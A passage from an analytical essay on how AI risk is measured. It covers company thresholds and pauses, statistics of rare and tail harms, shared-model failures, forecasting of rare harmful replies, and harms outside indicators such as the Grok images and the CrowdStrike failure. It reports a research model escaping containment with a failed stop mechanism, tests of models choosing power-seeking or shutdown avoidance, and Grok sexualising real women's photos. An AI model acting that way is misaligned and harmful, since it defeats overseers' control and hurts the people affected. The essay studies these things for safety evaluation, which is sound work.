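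Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. Neither company had published a numerical limit that outsiders could use to judge which was right.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism for stopping the model had also failed. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent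 at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter controls. The company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they stop the job automatically. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is much better than waiting half an hour for staff to decide, but the 35 seconds start when the order is given, so the total delay still depends on how quickly a person or a monitor detects the problem.

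### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic has moved away from thresholds with tests fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues trace this change through successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic described cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but postponed choosing a threshold. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview had done better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

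Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway and gave it only to selected organizations, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). So a company can act without a written limit, but outsiders could not have used the policy to predict the restriction or to tell when Anthropic should lift it.

Version 3.2, which was in force when Anterola and colleagues published their paper in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Unlike earlier versions, it does not specify the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. It calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic makes that judgement for each model in the report it publishes with the release.

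In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave the kind of help described in the threshold for novel weapons, if the threshold was read literally. The company considered the literal reading a poor guide to the risks the policy was about. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the wording.

If a threshold is only evidence of danger and turns out to be bad evidence, a company should replace it. But when a company does this after its own model has reached the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a bad threshold or evading a good one without a record of each change and the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about the frameworks they assessed, some of which had become weaker over time. Aviation's alert levels can also loosen after a bad year, but anyone with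 the data can work out by how much.

Both companies have sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when the results were unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally did this with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it was. When measurements are this uncertain, the rule for doubtful cases can matter as much as where the threshold is set.

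### When work may resume

An error budget refills over time. If 30 minutes of failures in one day put a GitLab team over its limit, and it has no other failures, the team is back within the limit once that day drops out of the 28-day window, even if nobody has fixed the cause. That may be enough for a passing fault, but the passage of time alone is a poor reason to start running a dangerous system again.

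OpenAI promised to resume after its September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition required something to change, but it relied on OpenAI's own judgement, and the company did not define how confident it had to be. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as an aspiration because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. Outsiders cannot examine OpenAI's confidence, but they could examine a safety case if the company published it.

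## Rare and very large harms

A company that sets a limit on a rare harm must find out whether its system meets it. If the harm has never happened, its measured rate is zero, which is within any limit. But zero failures in a hundred tries is far weaker evidence than zero in a hundred million, and a simple calculation can quantify the difference. With enough data, the calculation works even for a harm that happens once in a million replies. It is much less useful for tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large events.

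### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p, using natural logarithms (ln):

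(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

The bank in the earlier example set a limit of one leak of customer data per million replies. To show with 95% confidence that its assistant meets this limit, the bank needs 3 million replies without a leak. At 10 million replies every 28 days, it could collect them in just over eight days of normal use. Before release, it would have to invent 3 million realistic conversations and check every reply. If its checks catch only half of all leaks, it needs 6 million replies. Even if the checks catch every leak, a single leak during the test raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

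Even after 3 million replies without a leak, the bank cannot rule out a rate just under one in a million, which would mean nearly 1,000 leaks in the next billion replies. The test also rejects many good systems. An assistant that leaks once in 2 million replies leaks half as often as the bank allows, but has only a 22% chance of giving 3 million replies without a leak.

The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, so strictly speaking, the bank should restart the count whenever it updates the model or offers the assistant to a new group of customers.

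### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organization RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

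That distance shows only that the rate is below a ceiling. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing a safer car would take even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. In testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) compared the problem to that of teenage drivers, who need experience on the road to become safe but put others at risk while they gain it. Kalra suggested that regulators first allow a small number of cars, then raise the cap once those cars have proved safe.

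Waymo had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver by September 2020. Waymo (2020) said it relied on simulation, closed-course tests and hazard analysis as well as road miles, and considered no single approach sufficient. By September 2026 its cars had driven 271 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026).

Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but that doesn't settle whether its fatality rate is as low as the benchmark for human drivers. The 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. Waymo has also changed its software during those miles, and it operates in selected cities, while the benchmark covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles.

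Injuries are common enough to support much firmer conclusions. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If those 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The margin of error for a count of 185 is about plus or minus 14%, so chance cannot explain the gap, although an unfair comparison with human drivers still could. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

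### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some software has to be far more reliable than a car. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers programs such as those that control aircraft. Engineers typically require these programs to have a chance of failure between one in 10 million and one in a billion during a mission of one to ten hours. If a program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see one failure. That is about 1.1 million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

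Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating. The failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and a statistical model can project when it will be low enough. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because each remaining bug appears more rarely than the one before.

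Language models are easier to test in one respect, because an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model and collect replies much faster than users would ask for them. An aircraft's control program must respond to inputs many times a second for as long as the flight lasts, so an hour of testing represents at most an hour of flight for each copy. Butler and Finelli's calculations allow for faster testing and show that if a program receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it in 1.3 years.

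An AI company is limited by how many replies it can judge. To support a claim that its model fails at most once in a billion replies, it would need 3 billion replies without a failure. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, people would have to recheck 30 million of them. The company would also need 3 billion requests that resemble what users will ask, including requests from people trying to misuse the model.

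Aviation achieved its very low accident rates mainly through experience. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak puts the current rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took about 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. Barak expects AI to change too quickly to be made safe this way, and points out that AI has no single outcome to track, whereas aviation can track whether a plane landed safely.

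### When a few events do most of the damage

Even a perfectly accurate failure rate does not limit harm if some failures are vastly worse than others. The ceiling on harm given earlier multiplies each limit by the most harm that one failure could do, so there is no ceiling if the harm from one failure has no maximum.

Statisticians often describe very uneven losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss falls as a power of its size. If the smallest loss is 1 and the exponent is 1.1, then:

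chance that a loss exceeds x = 1/x¹·¹

The average loss is 1.1 ÷ (1.1 − 1) = 11, but half of all losses are below 1.9. Only one event in 2,048 causes a loss above 1,024. These losses average 11 × 1,024 = 11,264, so they contribute 11,264 ÷ 2,048 = 5.5 to the overall average, which is half of it.

Suppose a regulator studies 500 events to learn how harmful they are. The chance that none of them exceeds 1,024 is (1 − 1/2,048)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. If none does, the regulator will typically find an average of about 5.5, half the true figure, and nothing in the sample will show that this is too low. A company could stay within a limit of 500 events every year and still cause far more harm in one year than in all the others combined.

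This result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Average loss | Events that cause half the expected loss | Chance that 500 events include none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 | 1 in 2.1 million | 99.98% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 78% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 0.04% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 8 | Almost zero |

If the exponent is 1.2, a sample of 500 events will almost certainly include some of the important ones. If it is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite and can't be estimated from any sample. The regulator would therefore need to know the exponent quite precisely, but the best evidence about it comes from the very large events that tend to be missing from the sample.

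Real losses have a maximum, because there are only so many people to hurt and so much property to destroy, and this makes the problem less severe. If the exponent is 1.1 but no loss can exceed 1 million, half the expected loss comes from about one event in 213, and the chance of missing all of these in a sample of 500 falls to about 10%. Nobody knows whether harms from AI follow this distribution, but the example shows that even a sample of several hundred incidents can miss the events that account for much of the expected loss.

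### When one model serves everyone

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance every year of a prescribing fault that harms 100 patients. The faults occur separately if each clinic has its own system, but if all the clinics use one AI model, a single fault could affect every clinic in the same year.

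| | Separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients harmed a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A typical year | About 1,000 | None |
| A bad year, about once a century | About 1,800 | 100,000 |

The separate systems would almost never exceed a limit of 2,000 harmed patients a year. The shared model would also stay within the limit in 99 years out of 100, and its record would usually look better because it would show no harm at all.

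The shared model has a 1% yearly risk of a fault, so it has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A statistician who counted those years as 10,000 clean clinic-years would use the rule of three to conclude that the yearly risk is at most 0.03%. The true risk is 33 times that. Because all the clinics depend on one model, the ten years amount to ten trials, which can only show that the yearly risk is below about 26%. Similarly, when a million people use one model, their clean record may be little more evidence against a shared fault than a single user's would be.

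A shared fault can also use up an error budget faster than anyone can react. The bank's assistant sends about 250 replies a minute and is allowed 130 data leaks a year. If a bad update caused a leak in every reply, the assistant would use up the year's budget in about 30 seconds. Releasing the update to 1% of customers first would stretch that to about 52 minutes, which might be long enough for someone to notice.

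To make critical software safer, engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence. If two versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure.

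Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers working separately can misunderstand the same difficult case. AI models that learn from similar data may also make similar mistakes, so a company that uses one model to check another should measure how often both are wrong.

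### Noise in incident statistics

Companies that run online services have far more incidents than aviation has crashes, but they too can struggle to tell whether things are improving. Many track the mean time to resolve an incident (MTTR). Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests checking whether most of a company's downtime comes from a few long incidents. If it does, incident lengths probably follow a power law, as the losses in the Pareto example did, and the average of a sample is a poor guide to the true average.

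In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report published by Google, Davidovič tested how well average incident length detects real progress. Davidovič simulated a product that shortened every incident by 10% at three companies, then compared the average with and without it. Although the product always worked, the average appeared to get worse in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third (quoted in Benninghoff, 2024, *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*).

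In the conference talk *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash describes a similar simulation using public data from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which holds more than 10,000 incident reports from about 600 organizations. Most companies' results were again too noisy for a 10% improvement to be detected reliably. The one company that came close had thousands of incidents, and even its average was sometimes misleading. Nash points out that a company can get more data for this measure only by having more incidents.

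Incident length may also be the wrong thing to average. The VOID found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity. People often disagree about when an incident began or ended, and some companies record the times automatically while others enter them by hand.

Counts of rarer events are even noisier. Benninghoff simulated a large firm that suffers a security breach about once every three years and then adopts a control that cuts the risk by 25%. Only 48% of simulations showed fewer breaches in the five years after the change than in the five years before, and 29% showed more. To see an improvement 96% of the time, the firm would need 250 years of records from before the change and another 250 from after.

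Benninghoff concludes that the only realistic way to test a security control is to pool data from many firms. Pooling could also help with AI incidents, since a hundred companies that each have one serious failure every ten years would together have about ten a year. But if many of those companies use the same model, their records are not independent, and the pooled figures will look more reliable than they are.

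These findings are a problem for anyone who treats a small change in an incident average as evidence about safety. They matter less for triggers, because a company can investigate every breach without first showing that breaches have become more common.

### Forecasting rare replies from small tests

A yes-or-no count discards information, because a model that almost gave a dangerous answer scores the same as one that was nowhere near it. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. Their method relies on variation in a language model's responses to the same request.

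For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model will show a particular behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. They call this the request's elicitation probability. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, even though a single try would almost certainly end in a refusal. They then forecast how high the probability will be for the worst request in a much larger set:

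1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line through them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher on the other.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of requests the model will receive after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at the high end.

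An imaginary model illustrates the effect. Suppose the worst of 100 test requests has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, and under the method's assumption it will halve again with each tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces a dangerous reply |
|---|---|
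| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

An ordinary test with one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would very probably find nothing wrong. The company can see from the forecast that someone will probably find a request that works fairly often by the time a million requests have come in.

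The method can also estimate the chance of at least one dangerous reply among all n requests:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The total risk from many requests can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

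Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared it with the true probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000.

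The new method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the test requests instead of only the ten worst, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. An underestimate could persuade a company to release a dangerous model, and the simpler method underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

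Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and looked for a key word that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

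They also tested the forecasting method on harmful choices by the model itself, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not predict what it does when it can act freely.

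#### What the forecasts assume

The test requests must resemble the ones that people will send after release. A company with records of past use can reasonably assume this, but people who want to misuse a model will change their approach when their first attempts fail. The ten worst test requests must also be extreme enough to show where the rest of the line goes. With only ten points, one unusual request can change the line's slope considerably.

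Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They expect the method to work for billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and an error in the slope of the line makes the forecast less accurate the further the line is extended.

The method is most useful as an early warning. A company could track the highest elicitation probability among recent requests and act when it starts to rise, before the model has given any dangerous replies.

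### Events with no precedent

These methods work best for rare outcomes of familiar situations. A company can use them to estimate how often its assistant will leak data or explain how to make a known poison, because it can describe the failure in advance, recognize it in a reply, and collect many similar requests. Forecasting from elicitation probabilities extends these estimates to failures that no test has produced yet, as long as someone has thought to look for them.

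Even if the company could forecast how often a model gives a dangerous reply, it would also need data on what people do with such replies to estimate the harm. The worst cases may be missing from that data, as they were from the regulator's sample.

Shared failures are harder to estimate because all of a model's users may count as a single trial. More requests help to reveal a fault that depends on a request's wording, but they help much less with a fault that appears only when outside conditions change for everyone at once, as when a new kind of cyberattack emerges. To learn how often such changes happen, a company has to wait for them or try to create them in a test.

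This method cannot estimate the rate of an event with no precedent. Suppose a company worries that a large group of AI agents might disable a country's payment system. It cannot collect similar events or treat each quiet day as an independent trial, because the agents' abilities and the payment system keep changing. Even if nothing changed, a thousand quiet days would give an upper bound of three events per thousand days, or about one a year, which is far too high to be reassuring. The rate might also be extremely low, so the lack of a good estimate is not evidence that disaster is likely.

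A company can sometimes limit such a loss without estimating its probability. In the Pareto example, capping every loss at 1,000 would reduce the average loss from 11 to about 6 and guarantee that 500 events would cost no more than 500,000 in total. A bank could cap the payments its AI agents make. It would need to cap the total as well as each payment, since a shared fault could repeat a small loss thousands of times. These caps would limit losses even from a fault nobody had foreseen, provided the agents could not get around them, but they would not limit the harm from bad advice.

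## Harms that no indicator covers

A company with enough data can estimate the rate of almost any harm it has decided to count. Its choice depends largely on its contracts, which set out its obligations, and its logs, which record what happens during use. Both concern customers and users, so they leave out harms to people who are neither, which economists call externalities. They also leave out losses that take years to appear and losses spread so thinly that nobody complains. The ceiling on total harm given earlier holds only if the indicators cover every route to harm, and they can easily miss these.

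### What a cloud provider promises

*Nines are Not Enough* (Mogul and Wilkes, 2019) explains why it is hard to write good targets for cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage. Most agreements cover whether the service is up, but not whether the provider has set aside enough capacity to keep it fast. Providers also want to limit refunds to rare, egregious failures, so they often set contract targets far below normal performance. Mogul and Wilkes, who both worked at Google, think few customers would be happy with a service that only just met those targets.

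The refund depends on how much of the service failed, not on how much money the customer lost. Suppose an online shop uses the search service in Ross and Rensin's example, and an outage lasting all of Black Friday makes 10% of the month's queries fail. The shop might lose $300,000 in sales. If 10% of queries failed in a quiet month, that might cost the shop $5,000. The contract sets the refund at $2,000 in both cases. Shoppers who could not buy their presents get nothing from the provider, because they have no contract with it.

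Measurement can also slow the service or intrude on customers' privacy, so providers often store only summaries. A provider that keeps only five-minute averages cannot tell whether it met a promise about every minute. Some losses also appear too late to be included in any monthly measurement. If a provider damages stored files, the customer may not find out for years or even decades.

Mogul and Wilkes suggest that customers and providers should each state what the other can expect, and share the risk of surprises. That could make contracts fairer to the people who sign them, but it does little for anyone else, and even a customer may struggle to prove a loss. If one customer's software slows down another's and the provider fails to notice, the second customer has no easy way to show what happened. Mogul and Wilkes think providers may have to support third-party audits.

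### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, or 0.18% of a 30-day window. But this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta says it lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs but saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta and Georgia law both cap the damages, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to win a few million dollars at most, the Australian outlet 2LT reports. An award of $5 million would cover 1% of Delta's $500 million net loss.

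Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that a Georgia judge had allowed much of the case to proceed, including the claim that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike said in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the accounts it filed in March 2026, that the two sides were still gathering evidence and that it could not estimate what it might have to pay.

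According to the same note, CrowdStrike's own expenses from the failure were $178 million over two financial years, after insurance. That is a little over a third of what Delta alone says it lost. CrowdStrike had also offered settlements to some customers, but it describes the total as immaterial and says insurance will cover all of it.

Passengers sued CrowdStrike over delayed and cancelled flights, but a federal court dismissed the case in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026. United Airlines, by contrast, had insurance. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), seven insurers paid and United is suing the eighth for its $5 million share. Part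 of the cost of CrowdStrike's mistake therefore appears in the accounts of insurers that had no role in the update.

A cap on damages can be reasonable, because a software company that had to cover every customer's lost sales would charge far more, and an airline can buy insurance instead. But these reasons only concern who should pay. A company that judged the failure by its refunds, or by the 78 minutes, would badly underestimate the harm.

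### Sexualised images made with Grok

CrowdStrike's customers could at least complain to the company and sue it, but the women harmed by Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had no relationship with the product. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. In ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters journalists counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, and Grok fully carried out at least 21 of them.

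The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones. It did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented, so the total is not a count of victims, though even a small fraction of it would be a great many people.

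In each of these cases, the user got the picture he asked for within seconds. A woman whose photograph he used had no conversation with Grok to rate, and might not have known the picture existed. An indicator based on users' ratings, completed requests or repeat visits could have improved while the harm grew.

The harm could be counted. An outside group with no access to xAI's systems estimated it within weeks, and xAI could have tracked how often Grok fulfilled requests to undress people in photographs. The usual advice about badly chosen indicators applies, but a company has to think of the people in the pictures before it can choose an indicator for them. Even then, a count of images would not measure the effect on a woman whose colleagues or children saw one.

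Most of the response came from outside the company. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. X had restricted image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers on 9 January, which reduced the number of users who could make the images but gave the people in them no say. The British prime minister's office criticised the restriction for turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

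### An AI tutor that may have lowered grades

Some harms to users also don't appear in a product's logs. Before offering an AI study assistant to all its 40,000 students, the University of Maryland tested it in a randomised trial. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and drew on materials that instructors had selected. In autumn 2025, the researchers gave it to the classes of 15 randomly chosen instructors and withheld it from the classes of 15 others, who taught the same or similar courses. The classes had 2,379 students.

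In courses with classes in both groups, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A fall of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Grades appeared to fall more than twice as much for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

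Nobody could have found this by reading the tutor's replies, which might all have been correct. Liu and colleagues classified what students asked for, and 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. These figures suggest that students were not using the assistant much like a tutor, but they don't show that anyone learned less. To find the effect of access, researchers need a second number that no log contains:

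effect of access = average grade with access − average grade without access

#### How strong the evidence is

The trial's headline result is open to serious doubt, because hardly anyone used the tutor. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. The estimated drop in grades across all the courses in the trial was 0.29 standard deviations. If only the students who used the tutor were affected, their grades must have fallen by an average of 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which a few questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to do.

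Access to the tutor might also have changed classes in other ways, for example if instructors relied on it and offered less help. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers assigned the tutor to instructors, not to individual students, so for differences between instructors the sample is 30, not 2,379. Suppose some instructors mark more harshly than others, so that average grades vary between instructors by 0.4 standard deviations. Two random groups of 15 instructors would then typically differ by about 0.15 standard deviations even if the tutor had no effect. Comparing similar courses reduces this problem but does not remove it.

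*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. The wider release is on hold. Letting the trial trigger a delay was sensible, since the university could act without first proving that the tutor was harmful.

#### Trials that found gains

Most of the other evidence is more favourable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI during one study session raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average gain across 14 other studies was 0.19. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes, where instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), students in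 18 Tennessee middle schools practised mathematics with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from similar practice without AI.

How a school sets up the tutor may explain some of the difference. Maryland's instructors could turn on a mode that guides students towards an answer, but Bartanen notes that only two had it on at the end of term.

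What researchers measure also matters. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a trial with 153 students who were learning to write proofs. Those who received an AI system early scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On an exam that everyone took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, a difference that could be due to chance. A school that tracked only homework would have recorded an improvement, although the exam results did not show that students had learned more.

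### What a comparison can and cannot find

A company might compare people who use its product a lot with people who don't, to avoid the expense of a randomised trial. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes such a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But keener pupils might have practised more, and might have scored higher even without the tutor. Random assignment avoids this problem because keenness does not affect who gets access.

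Trials have a blind spot of their own, which is any effect that reaches both groups. Let b be the average outcome without the product, d its effect on people who have access, and s its effect on everyone. Then:

measured difference = (b + d + s) − (b + s) = d

Suppose an AI tool lets job seekers send ten times as many applications, and the extra volume delays every employer's decision by a month. A trial that gave the tool to half the applicants could find that they got more interviews than the other half. The delay would not show up in the comparison because both groups had to wait the extra month. Researchers could detect it by comparing towns that have the tool with towns that don't, but that would be far more expensive and might still fail if employers recruit across several towns. Once everyone in a country uses a product, there may be no comparison group left.

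The Maryland trial also lasted only one semester. If reliance on AI weakens a skill over ten years, a trial would need to run for most of that time to detect the effect, and the company would have replaced the model many times before the trial ended.

### Reports from people outside the product

Reporting systems suit harms that somebody notices. A woman who finds an altered photograph of herself knows that something is wrong, even though no indicator has changed. She needs to be able to report it without an account with the company, and somebody has to act on the report, which did not happen when customers warned Optus.

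The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the system for reporting it. California's SB-53 requires the state to let both developers and the public report "critical safety incidents", but the term covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary case of altered photographs would not qualify.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often harm occurs. If complaints double, harm may have doubled, or a newspaper may have told people where to complain. A thousand complaints could come from most of the victims or from one in a hundred of them. Reports are more useful for starting an investigation. They will also miss people who don't know they have been harmed. For example, a student at Maryland whose grade fell from a B to a C would probably have blamed the exam.

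### Writing down what nobody will measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. NIST asks them to measure the most significant risks first and to document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". It also asks them to set up ways to track risks that current methods cannot assess well, and a process for affected communities, not just users, to report problems.

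The wording separates risks a company chooses not to measure from risks nobody can measure, which look the same on a dashboard. If the company has chosen not to measure a risk, perhaps because of cost, somebody can challenge that choice. If nobody can measure the risk, the company needs other grounds for going ahead. In Grok's case, a manager might have hesitated if required to sign an honest entry, such as "We do not measure harm to people in edited photographs. We could count these edits but do not, and nobody has asked the people affected."

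Such a record does not reduce the risks it lists. The framework is voluntary, and a company can list a dozen unmeasured harms and release its product anyway. Auditors and regulators can still use the list to see where good scores are no evidence of safety. But a company that admits serious harms lie outside its indicators can no longer claim, as the formal definition would allow, that a system is safe because every indicator is within its limit.

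### How wide "safety" should be

A defender of the definition could object that lower grades, lost airline revenue and slow recruitment are real harms but have little to do with safety. If "safety" covers all of them, the word may stop being useful.

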